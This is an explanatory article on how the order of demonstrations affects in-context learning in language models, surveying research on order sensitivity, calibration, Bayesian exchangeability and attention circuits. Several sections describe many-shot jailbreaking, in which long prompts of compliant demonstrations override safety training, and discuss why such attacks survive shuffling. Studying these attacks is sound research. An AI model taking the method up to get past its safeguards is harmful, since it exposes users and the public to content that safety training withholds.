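# Demonstration order in in-context learning, and why many-shot jailbreaks seem to survive shuffling

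## Learning from examples in a prompt, and what shuffling them tests

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The prompt is the text a user supplies, and the weights are the numbers set during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term along with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, researchers usually fitted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a few worked examples into the prompt, added an unanswered question, and let GPT-3 continue the text. On some tasks the results rivalled those of fine-tuned models.

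A worked example of this kind, an input together with its answer, is a demonstration, or shot. An n-shot prompt contains n of them. The target query is the final question, which the model must answer itself. Here is a four-shot prompt for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a review is favourable:

```
Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot goes nowhere. Sentiment: negative
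Review: I would watch it again tomorrow. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours of tedium. Sentiment: negative
Review: The acting is better than the script. Sentiment:
```

And here are the same four demonstrations in another order, with the same target query:

```
Review: I would watch it again tomorrow. Sentiment: positive
Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours of tedium. Sentiment: negative
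Review: The plot goes nowhere. Sentiment: negative
Review: The acting is better than the script. Sentiment:
```

A language model may well answer differently when the demonstrations are reordered, even though the task is the same and a person sorting reviews would have no reason to change their answers. Order sensitivity is how much a model's results change when the same demonstrations appear in a different order. Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders, so an experimenter can try them all. Twelve have about 479 million, so experiments on longer prompts test only a small sample of the possible orders.

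Brown and colleagues did not settle whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it saw in training. Sentiment classification is a poor test of this, because a model already associates "tedium" with "negative". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, avoided this problem by using invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". Their models still labelled new sentences correctly, and the link between "foo" and positive sentiment can only have come from the prompt.

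### How a model processes a prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, called the token's representation, which each layer of the model updates. Much of the updating happens through attention, in which components called attention heads add a weighted mixture of information from other tokens to the current token's representation. The weights sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token.

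In the models relevant here, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. The first demonstration's representation is therefore unaffected by the other demonstrations, while the last one's can be influenced by all of them. Swapping the two changes both representations. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives this left-to-right processing as the reason that order matters at all. The target query comes after every demonstration in either order, so it can attend to all of them.

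In the three models that Gao and Gao analyzed, each with three to four billion parameters, attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of a sentence into the label token that follows it. Heads in the upper layers, operating at the end of the target query, then pick out the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence. This kind of lookup need not depend on the order of the examples. Order could still matter because the models process text from left to right, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

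### Refusal and the many-shot jailbreak

Chat models get further training after they learn to predict text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, describe the usual recipe as fine-tuning on instructions followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model's own responses are scored. Safety training is the part that makes the model decline harmful requests. These responses, called refusals, are often very short. The sample refusal in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) is an apology and a reminder to follow security guidelines.

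A many-shot jailbreak is a long prompt with many demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests, meant to make the model comply too. With enough demonstrations, in-context learning can override safety training. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied prompts with hundreds of demonstrations and found the attack effective on the most widely used closed models of the time.

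Prompts of that length had only recently become possible. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations according to Brown and colleagues. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could take in 128,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash could take in a million.

Researchers usually summarise such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of target queries on which the jailbreak draws a harmful answer. A judge, typically another language model, scores the answers. Ackerman and Panickssery used two judges and prompted each for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response was appropriate.

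### Three ways to measure an order effect

The **spread of accuracy** is how far apart a model's accuracies lie when an experimenter runs the same target queries with the same demonstrations in different orders. With four demonstrations and a small version of GPT-3, Zhao and colleagues found that order alone could move accuracy on a sentiment task from 54.3% to 93.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. This is the range from the worst order to the best, which tends to widen as an experimenter tries more orders. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) instead reports the standard deviation across five random orders, which does not grow in the same way, so any comparison of the two measures needs a warning.

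The **flip rate** is the share of individual answers that change when the demonstrations are reordered, whether for better or worse. It can be large even when the spread is small. If a shuffle makes ten out of a hundred answers go from right to wrong and another ten go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 20%. The difference in accuracy between two orders can never be larger than the flip rate.

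Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) give a real example in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, though it involves the order of answer options, not demonstrations. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, their model's accuracy stayed between 90.2% and 93.2% across option orders, but its answers to 25.6% of the questions changed under at least one order. When they reordered demonstrations in a sentiment task, where the model was right about 96% of the time, only 6% to 8% of the target queries were sensitive to the order.

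Flip rates also depend on how researchers count. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, average the percentage of predictions that change under each of three shuffles. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, count an answer as flipped if any of several orders changes it, which gives higher rates. If each of three shuffles independently flipped 10% of the answers, the average would be 10%, but 27% of the answers would flip at least once. In practice the gap should be smaller, because the same borderline queries probably flip repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found rates from 10% to 33% across ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a five-way sentiment task with 25 demonstrations. Some of their orders also sorted the demonstrations by class, which a random shuffle would almost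 never do.

Answers can also change between runs of the same prompt when a model samples them at random in proportion to their probabilities. When Wang and colleagues ran an identical prompt twice this way, between 0% and 16% of answers changed, depending on the model. A flip rate means little unless it accounts for this noise, so they measured order effects under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token.

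**Change in margin.** Accuracy and flip rate both look only at the final answer. The margin looks at the probabilities behind it. It is the log-probability of one answer minus that of its rival:

$$m = \ln p(\text{positive}) - \ln p(\text{negative})$$

The margin m is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A margin of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a margin of 2 nats means the first is about seven times as likely as the second. The order effect is how much m changes after a shuffle. Gao and Gao shuffled twelve demonstrations and found that the mean margin over all their prompts did not change. But on half of the individual prompts, the margin changed by more than 1 nat, which multiplies or divides the odds by at least 2.7. These changes went in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

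The margin suits tasks with a fixed set of labels, but it is harder to apply to jailbreaks because refusals and harmful answers can be worded in many ways. Ackerman and Panickssery tracked the log-likelihood the model gave to a particular harmful response. This score is also continuous, but it is only half of a margin because it leaves out the likelihood of a refusal.

### Why a pass/fail score can stand still

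Suppose a model favours "positive" over "negative" by a margin of 4 nats under one order and 2.5 nats under another. If the two labels share all the probability, "positive" has dropped from 98.2% to 92.4%, and "negative" has become about four times as likely. Under greedy decoding the answer is "positive" both times, so a pass/fail score shows no order effect. If the margin had started at 0.5 nats, the same drop of 1.5 nats would have taken it to minus 1 and changed the answer to "negative". The shuffle shifts the margin equally in both cases, but the answer changes only when the margin starts close enough to zero.

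Zhao and colleagues plotted a case in which one sentiment prompt raised the probability of "positive" for most inputs, pushing many negative reviews just above the usual 50% cut-off, where they counted as errors. With the same probabilities, moving the cut-off to 68% raised accuracy to 94%. A prompt can shift all of a model's scores together, and the number of answers that change then depends on how many scores were already close to the cut-off.

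Jailbreaks have shown the same pattern. As Ackerman and Panickssery added demonstrations, the likelihood of the harmful response rose steadily, but the judges' verdicts did not rise from the start. Attacks with four demonstrations were generally ineffective, while the untuned model was highly susceptible at 48, about the most that fit in its context window. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't capture differences between responses that get the same verdict, so shuffling could make a harmful answer less detailed or less probable without changing the attack success rate.

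### The puzzle

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) found that the order of examples in a few-shot prompt could make the difference between near state-of-the-art performance and random guessing. *PANDAS* (2025), a paper on many-shot jailbreaks, reports a small test in which most prompts that had already succeeded still succeeded after their examples were shuffled. Both kinds of prompt work through in-context learning, so one might expect both to be sensitive to order.

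The two observations differ in the number of demonstrations as well as in the presence of a jailbreak. The best-known order effects come from prompts with about four demonstrations, while many-shot jailbreaks use far more. Bertsch and colleagues found that ordinary classification becomes less sensitive to order in longer prompts, so part of the contrast might appear without any harmful content.

The kind of task also differs. A sentiment prompt contains demonstrations with opposing labels, so their order determines which label is nearest the target query. The demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak all push the model towards the same kind of answer, so a compliant answer comes last in every order. Task type also matters among harmless tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, order mattered little for classification with many demonstrations, but for reasoning problems the variation between orders grew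 as demonstrations were added.

The few-shot and jailbreak findings also use different measures. The few-shot findings are mostly accuracies over a whole test set, including borderline queries. The jailbreak finding is a count of passes and fails among prompts that had already passed once, and such a count can stay steady even if the underlying probabilities change considerably.

Since length, unanimity and the coarseness of the score all change at once, any of them, or some mixture, could explain why jailbreaks survive shuffling. To separate them, an experimenter would need to vary one while holding the others fixed, for instance by shuffling a harmless prompt with equally many unanimous demonstrations and recording the margin along with the final answer.

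## How much order changes the results of short prompts

*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (January 2021) describes a method that searches for the training questions most similar to each test question and puts them into the prompt as demonstrations. On a set of factual questions, this raised GPT-3's score from 28.6%, with random demonstrations, to 41.6%. Reordering the chosen demonstrations changed the score much less. Five orders, including most similar first and most similar last, gave scores between 41.6% and 42.8%, and the paper concludes that order has no significant impact on the method.

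That experiment was not well suited to finding an order effect. Each prompt held 64 demonstrations, and each question had its own set, so an order that hurt performance on one question could easily help on the next.

A month later, Zhao and colleagues reused the same few demonstrations for every test question, so a bad order could lower accuracy across the whole test. They drew ten random sets of four from SST-2, a collection of film review sentences labeled positive or negative, and ran every order of each set through the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The swing from 54.3% to 93.4% comes from this experiment. Changing the order could matter as much as changing the examples, or more. Order also mattered with only two demonstrations. The model scored 88.5% with a negative review followed by a positive one, and 51.3% with the same two reviews swapped.

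Zhao and colleagues attributed much of this to a bias towards particular labels, including those nearest the end of the prompt, and proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The experimenter replaces the test review with an empty input such as "N/A", which should get 50% for each label. With one two-shot prompt, the empty input got 61.8% for "positive". The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, then chooses the label with the larger result. A review that the model scores at 58% positive then gets 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative.

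With four demonstrations, calibration raised the small GPT-3's mean accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. That mean covers five sets of examples, each in one arbitrary order, so it doesn't measure how much of the order effect calibration removes. Lu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Calibration greatly increased accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

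### Good orders do not carry over between models

Lu and colleagues posted their paper in April 2021. Two months later, *Reordering Examples Helps during Priming-based Few-Shot Learning* (2021) also treated few-shot learning as a search for the right order. Lu and colleagues' paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The paper's main illustration uses four SST-2 reviews, two positive and two negative, in all 24 possible orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL was over 90% accurate with some orders, about as good as models trained on more than 60,000 labelled reviews, but close to chance with others.

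An order that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. One order scored 88.7% on GPT-2 XL but 51.6% on the next size down, which has 0.8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05. When they looked only at the sequence of labels, such as two negatives followed by two positives, they also found no pattern that worked across models.

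The 0.05 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. In the paper's main results, the largest GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, which is one or two answers on a test of 256. When a model does almost equally well under every order, its ranking of the orders is mostly noise, so it should correlate little with any other ranking. The drop from 88.7% to 51.6% is far too large to explain that way.

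Despite the 0.6, the largest model was still sensitive to order. On Subj, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is subjective or objective, its mean accuracy was 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The 2.7-billion-parameter model had a smaller standard deviation on Subj, 2.9 points, but its mean accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing, so a bad order could hardly lower it.

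### Choosing an order without labelled data

Anyone with a few hundred labelled examples could test each order on them and keep the best. Lu and colleagues considered this a kind of cheating, because the whole appeal of few-shot learning is that it needs only a few labelled examples. So they had the model write its own test inputs:

1. Put the four demonstrations into each of the 24 possible orders.
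2. Let the model continue each prompt, so that it writes new examples in the same format.
3. Pool the new sentences and throw away the labels the model wrote for them, since these may be wrong.
4. Run every order on this pool, score the resulting predictions, and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

The scoring relies on something they had noticed about bad orders: most of them made the model give nearly every input the same label. Their better score, global entropy, measures how evenly an order spreads its predictions over the labels:

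$$\text{GlobalE} = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the pooled sentences that get label $v$. If the model labels 12 of 24 pooled sentences positive and 12 negative, the order scores 0.69, the maximum for two labels, compared with 0.29 if it labels 22 positive and 2 negative. Their other score, local entropy, is the entropy of the model's label probabilities for each sentence, averaged over the pool, so orders that make the model very confident about everything score low.

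Neither score measures accuracy. If an order led the model to divide the sentences evenly among the labels, its global entropy would be perfect even if every label were wrong. The method works only because bad orders usually fail by making the model favor some labels over others.

Across eleven classification tasks, choosing orders by global entropy improved accuracy over a typical order by an average of 13% in relative terms, and choosing them by local entropy improved it by 9.6%. The gains were very uneven. On SST-2, GPT-2 XL rose from 66.8% to 81.8%, not far below the 86.1% that the four best orders achieved, while the largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%, where even the best orders reached only 94.7%.

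The gains look smaller on newer models. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, tried both scores on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With four demonstrations, the chosen orders were between 0.1 points worse and 1.6 points better than an unsorted order, averaged over five tasks. This may not be a faithful repeat, because Batorski and Swoboda describe the scores as favouring confident predictions, which is the reverse of the original. But there was also less to gain, since using labelled examples to pick the best of many random orders added only about 2.5 points on average. The gain was less than a point on film reviews and between five and six points on Subj, which the largest GPT-3 had also struggled with.

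### Order against the choice of examples

Much of the later research on prompts focused on which examples to include, assuming that their order mattered less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the effects of example choice and order on the same scale. It covers 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Its sensitivity measurements use seven datasets, including news classification, multiple-choice exam questions and mathematics problems. The prompts had 8 to 28 demonstrations, more than the early four-shot prompts.

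For each model and dataset, the researchers built ten sets of demonstrations, put each set into ten orders, and ran all 100 prompts on the same 500 test questions. To use the same order for different sets, they sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and defined an order as a fixed rearrangement of the sorted list.

This gives a ten-by-ten grid in which $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy of set $i$ in order $j$. Each row holds one set in all ten orders, and each column holds all ten sets in one order. Li and colleagues took the standard deviation within each row and averaged over the rows, then did the same for the columns:

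$$\sigma_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{SD}(a_{i1},\dots,a_{i,10}) \qquad \sigma_{\text{selection}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \operatorname{SD}(a_{1j},\dots,a_{10,j})$$

Their ratio is $r = \sigma_{\text{selection}} / \sigma_{\text{order}}$. If r is above 1, changing the examples matters more than reordering them.

Averaged over all models and datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.0197 (about 2.0 percentage points) for order and 0.0225 (about 2.3 points) for selection. Replacing every demonstration thus moved accuracy only about 14% more than reshuffling the old ones. The ratio of selection to order, r, was higher for mathematics (1.58 on one dataset and 1.33 on the other) than for classification (about 1.1 on average).

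A ratio near 1 shows that reordering a given set of examples is about as disruptive as replacing it, but not that some orders are good whatever examples fill them. Suppose that no order and no set is better than any other on average, but that particular combinations of the two work well. Accuracy would then vary as much along the rows as down the columns, and r would still be about 1.

Larger models showed only a weak tendency to be steadier. In the Qwen2.5 family, the order figure fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at seven billion. In the Llama 3 family, it fell from 1.8 to 1.5, then rose to 2.8 for the largest model, mostly because of DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries to be sorted into 14 categories. In a separate search over 128 orders, that model averaged 32.6% on DBPedia and reached 64.3% with the best order. This gap is within the range of results from 2021,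 but it was unusual here. The three-billion-parameter Llama averaged 77.9% on the same task and gained only about two points from the best order.

GPT-5 nano had the lowest ratio, 0.85, so reordering the examples mattered more than replacing them. Li and colleagues describe it as seemingly the most order-sensitive model they tested, but that is true only relative to its sensitivity to which examples are chosen. Its order sensitivity was 2.3 points, lower than that of three of the open models.

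They also tested, for nine models, whether the order that worked best on one of two sets of mathematics problems also worked well on the other.

| Test dataset | Average order | Best order from the other dataset | Its own best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 43.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.8% | 14.5% | 18.8% |

The borrowed orders did no better than random ones. This is hardly surprising, because the sorted list for mathematics problems is alphabetical, so a rule like "move the third item to the front" picks out unrelated problems in the two datasets. The result counts against any simple rule about positions, but it doesn't show whether, for example, putting hard problems last would help on both. Lu and colleagues' comparison between models is more informative because they kept the demonstrations the same.

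### Have newer models become less sensitive?

The 39-point figure is the gap between a very good and a very bad order in a striking case, while the 2-point figure is a standard deviation averaged over many models and tasks, so the two can't be compared directly. If accuracies followed a bell curve, 24 orders with a standard deviation of 2 points would typically span about 8 points. By this rough comparison, the second effect is about five times smaller than the first, rather than twenty.

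Even this comparison is between experiments that differ in several ways, any of which could change the size of the order effect. The early experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-3, mostly on two-way choices with four demonstrations. Li and colleagues used newer models, more demonstrations, and tasks with up to 14 labels or free-form answers.

Two tasks appear in both papers: DBPedia and AG News, in which the model sorts news items into four topics. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on AG News in percentage points:

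| Model | Parameters | Year of paper | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 2022 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 2022 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 2022 | 1.7 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 2025 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 2025 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 2025 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 27 billion | 2025 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | undisclosed | 2025 | 3.8 |

The 2022 figures seem to include changes of examples as well as of order, so the effect of order alone was probably somewhat smaller. Allowing for that, the small Gemma model is no steadier than the small GPT-3, and GPT-5 nano is less steady than the largest GPT-3. Results on DBPedia are also mixed, at 0.9 points for the largest GPT-3, 0.5 for Gemma-3 and 6.1 for GPT-5 nano. Some newer models are much steadier than old ones of similar size, but the results on these two tasks don't show that the problem has gone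 away in general. Much of the apparent fall from 39 points comes from the choice of task and measure.

### How a small spread can hide many changed answers

All of these figures are accuracies over a whole test, so they can miss changes in individual answers. Take a test of 500 two-way questions. Suppose that 450 answers are the same under every order, and that the other 50 become independent coin tosses each time the demonstrations are reordered. The number of correct tosses has a standard deviation of

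$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 3.5$$

which is 3.5 answers out of 500, or about 0.7 percentage points. Yet any two orders disagree on about 25 questions, a flip rate of 5%, and over ten orders practically all 50 answers change at least once. An experimenter who saw only the 0.7 points might well conclude that order hardly matters.

Li and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of 2.0 points. If answers varied independently, about 390 of the 500 would have to be coin tosses to produce that much variation, and a model could not be expected to score much above 61% even if it got all the others right. Many of their models did better, so the answers probably change together. If each reordering made 20 borderline answers either all right or all wrong, with equal probability, the standard deviation would also be 2 points. A shift towards one label would do this if most of the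 borderline questions had the same correct answer.

Other kinds of change to a prompt show the same cancellation in real data. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by only 0.6 points. But its chance of answering a given question correctly moved by 4.9 points on average, after a correction for random sampling, and fell by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which reorders the answer options of multiple-choice questions, a Llama model had a flip rate of about 54% under each of two ways of asking, but its unevenness between answer positions was 5.56 under one and 0.81 under the other.

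Researchers can avoid the problem for demonstrations by scoring each question separately. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) takes the questions that a model gets right by majority vote over many orders and counts how many of them it gets wrong under at least one order.

In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the worst order of demonstrations for each question. They gave Llama-3-8B two to six demonstrations, tried every order, and scored its free-text answers by their overlap with a reference answer. The worst order scored at most half the average over all orders for more than 50% of the questions on one task and more than 80% on another. Six demonstrations have 720 orders, and the worst one can differ from question to question, so a single random shuffle would lower scores much less.

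## Why a transformer's answer depends on order

An ideal learner would give the same answer in every order, provided that the demonstrations are independent examples of one task. Suppose the learner starts with several hypotheses about the task and gives each hypothesis $\theta$ a prior probability $\pi(\theta)$. After demonstrations $z_1, \dots, z_n$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(\theta \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)$$

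Here $p(z_i \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood, the probability of demonstration $z_i$ if hypothesis $\theta$ is true. A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so the learner's beliefs and predictions do not depend on the order of the demonstrations.

Suppose a prompt uses the invented labels "foo" and "bar", and two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, that "foo" means positive or that it means negative. If one label in ten is wrong, each demonstration is nine times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Three demonstrations for the first hypothesis and one for the second give odds of 9 × 9 × 9 ÷ 9, or 81 to 1, in favor of the first. The order doesn't affect the result, because each demonstration raises or lowers the log-odds by about 2.2 nats at any position.

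A model treats observations as exchangeable if it gives them the same joint probability in every order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that the link between Bayesian learning and exchangeability also holds in reverse. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, under mild conditions, any model that treats its observations as exchangeable predicts exactly as some Bayesian learner would. The order effects that Lu and colleagues found therefore rule out exact Bayesian learning of this kind, but a model could still come close to it.

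### How far models are from the ideal

Falck and colleagues tested for exchangeability without shuffling, by checking one of its consequences, called the martingale property. Suppose a model is given 50 coin flips and predicts the probability of heads. It then generates 25 more flips and predicts again. The generated flips contain no new information, so the probability should stay the same on average over many runs. A model that fails this test cannot be exchangeable, but one that passes may still be sensitive to order.

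They compared six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, with a Bayesian learner. When the models generated 25 coin flips, most results fell within the range expected of the Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. Rare slips could explain part of this increase, because a model that goes wrong on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100. But with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they ran except GPT-3.5 clearly failed after generating only 50. They chose these small synthetic problems because the right answer is known.

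Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and measure how much the violations increase log loss, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose that probability is 0.9 under one order and 0.5 under another. The average loss is 0.40 nats. Averaging the two probabilities first gives 0.7, and a loss of 0.36 nats. The difference, 0.04 nats, is the average extra loss from using one arbitrary order instead of averaging the probabilities over both. It can never be negative, because the logarithm is concave.

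Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,200 multiple-choice exam questions, with eight demonstrations in 16 random orders. The penalty for depending on order was only 0.0023 nats. The probability the model assigned to the correct answer had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across orders. Of the 359 questions that the prediction averaged over orders got wrong, the model got 319 wrong under every order.

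These exam questions test knowledge that the model acquired in training, and the demonstrations mostly show the format, so their order had little effect. We can't infer from this small loss that order matters little in tasks with invented labels, where Gao and Gao found much larger order effects.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Attention on its own does not depend on token order, because it takes a weighted average over tokens, and an average is the same whatever the order of its terms. Transformers become sensitive to order in two ways.

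One reason is the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to earlier tokens. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* tests how much this can change a demonstration's representation by moving one of ten demonstrations through the prompt and comparing the representation of one of its tokens across positions. In a Llama-2 chat model, the similarity fell as low as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical direction, and the first position differed most from the rest. In Flan-T5-XL, a Google model in which all prompt tokens can attend to each other, the similarity typically stayed above 0.90.

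They also ran ten-shot prompts in 20 random orders. Of the questions that each model got right by majority vote, the table gives the share that it got wrong under at least one order:

| Model | Attention within the prompt | Five-way sentiment | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | both directions | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | both directions | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-2 chat, 7 billion | backwards only | 55.7% | 23.7% |
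| Llama-2 chat, 13 billion | backwards only | 58.4% | 19.5% |

Flan-T5-XXL got only 36% of the sentiment questions right, and it may have looked steady because it gave almost every review the same label. But Flan-UL2 was nearly as steady, and it was the most accurate model in the comparison, at 55%. The two groups of models also differ in their training, so the mask may not explain the whole gap.

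The other cause is position encoding, which lets a transformer distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Chlon and colleagues tested its role in Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the position numbers the model receives. These normally count up through the whole prompt, but the researchers restarted the count inside each demonstration, so the numbers no longer showed which demonstration came first. With 16 demonstrations, on a task where order carried no information, the variance between orders fell about 21-fold, so the standard deviation fell to a little over a fifth of its original value. Log loss rose by only 0.02 nats.

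The causal mask was still in place, so most of the order effect on this task must have come from the position numbers. But deleting position information raised log loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats on a second task, in which the first demonstration had a special role, so it is not a general fix.

Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips. Without position encoding, reordering the flips changed nothing, while each of four kinds of encoding produced a small order effect. They conclude that the encoding, not the transformer architecture, causes order effects. That conclusion goes too far for ordinary language models, because the researchers built the small models to ignore order when they had no encoding. A language model with several layers and a causal mask would still be sensitive to order even without position encoding.

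### From demonstrations to an answer, step by step

Gao and Gao traced the computation inside Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts had up to twelve short lines, each with a sentence and one of two labels. They mainly ran two prompts that differed in one place, copied an internal signal from one run into the other, and measured how much the margin changed.

Two terms are needed to follow the results. In attention, each token has a key, which determines how much attention it attracts, and a value, which is the information that an attention head copies from it. In Qwen, the steps are:

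1. **Storage.** Each label token becomes a memory slot. Its value holds the label, "foo" or "bar". About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of the preceding sentence into its key.
2. **Checking for repeats.** Other heads detect whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the heads that would read the slots mostly attend to the very first token instead, and no label gets much support.
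3. **Classifying the new sentence.** A small number of heads, two of them especially important, write the class of the new sentence at the end of the target query.
4. **Reading.** About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, compare this class with the keys and copy labels from the slots that match.
5. **Braking.** About two dozen heads, the brakes, write against the label that appeared most recently.
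6. **Output.** Heads in the last six layers, together with other components, turn the result into probabilities for the two labels.

Two kinds of change to the prompt provide evidence that keys and values play separate roles. When Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the values at the label tokens accounted for 86% of the resulting change in margin. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats, and the keys alone accounted for 2.35 nats of the drop. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the slot seems to pass on the class and little else about the sentence.

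None of this storage and matching requires a particular order. The order effect comes mainly from the readers. A reader scores each slot and divides its attention in proportion to the exponential of the scores. The scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first slot to the last, so if those two slots match the new sentence equally well, the last gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first.

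That is large compared with a single reader's preference for the matching class, which is typically only 0.2 to 0.4 nats, so a reader can attend more to a recent slot of the wrong class than to an early slot of the right one. The model still tends to answer correctly, presumably because both labels usually appear both early and late in the prompt. The preference for late slots then partly cancels between the labels, while the preference for the matching class adds up across the readers.

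### Recency bias and the heads that oppose it

Recency bias is the tendency to favour the answers shown in the last demonstrations in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had already found it in GPT-3, and the readers' preference for late slots is a likely source. When Gao and Gao disabled the 24 brakes in Qwen, the model favoured whichever label came last. When the brakes were working, they roughly cancelled this bias with twelve demonstrations, but with six they biased the model against the latest label.

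The brakes also make the model less confident. Disabling them raised the margin in favour of the correct label by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while disabling 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats.

A model can be balanced on average and still be sensitive to order on individual prompts. Shuffling twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged, but this is weak evidence of balance. If the demonstrations were already in random order, as they appear to be in the sample prompts, a shuffle only replaces one random order with another. The mean over many prompts should then stay the same however sensitive the model is to order. Gao and Gao give better evidence for balance by comparing margins across positions of the last matching demonstration, with and without the brakes.

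Half of the individual prompts showed a change of more than 1 nat. The mean margin with twelve demonstrations was only about 0.7 nats, so a change that large would often be enough to reverse the answer.

This account covers only two labels, short sentences, at most twelve demonstrations in most tests, and models with three to four billion parameters. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but did not look at larger ones. They also fitted a formula for the readers' attention on twelve-shot prompts and tested it on eighteen-shot prompts. The median error in the share of attention on matching slots was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, while they had hoped for less than 0.07. If the formula fails at eighteen demonstrations, we can't assume that the balance between readers and brakes holds at several hundred.

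### A simplified model: position weight times evidence

The following model is this reference's own illustration, not a result from any of the papers. It leaves out almost everything except unequal weights. Each position i has a fixed weight $w_i$, and the demonstration placed there supplies evidence $e_i$, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. The total pull on the answer is

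$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i e_i$$

Suppose four positions have weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so that later demonstrations count more. Two demonstrations supply +1 each and two supply −1 each. There are 24 orders, but only six different sequences of evidence:

| Evidence, first to last | Total pull |
|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | −0.4 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | −0.2 |
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0 |
| −1, +1, +1, −1 | 0 |
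| −1, +1, −1, +1 | +0.2 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | +0.4 |

Depending on their order, the same four demonstrations can favour either label or neither. When nothing else biases the model toward a label for the target query, the order alone determines its answer.

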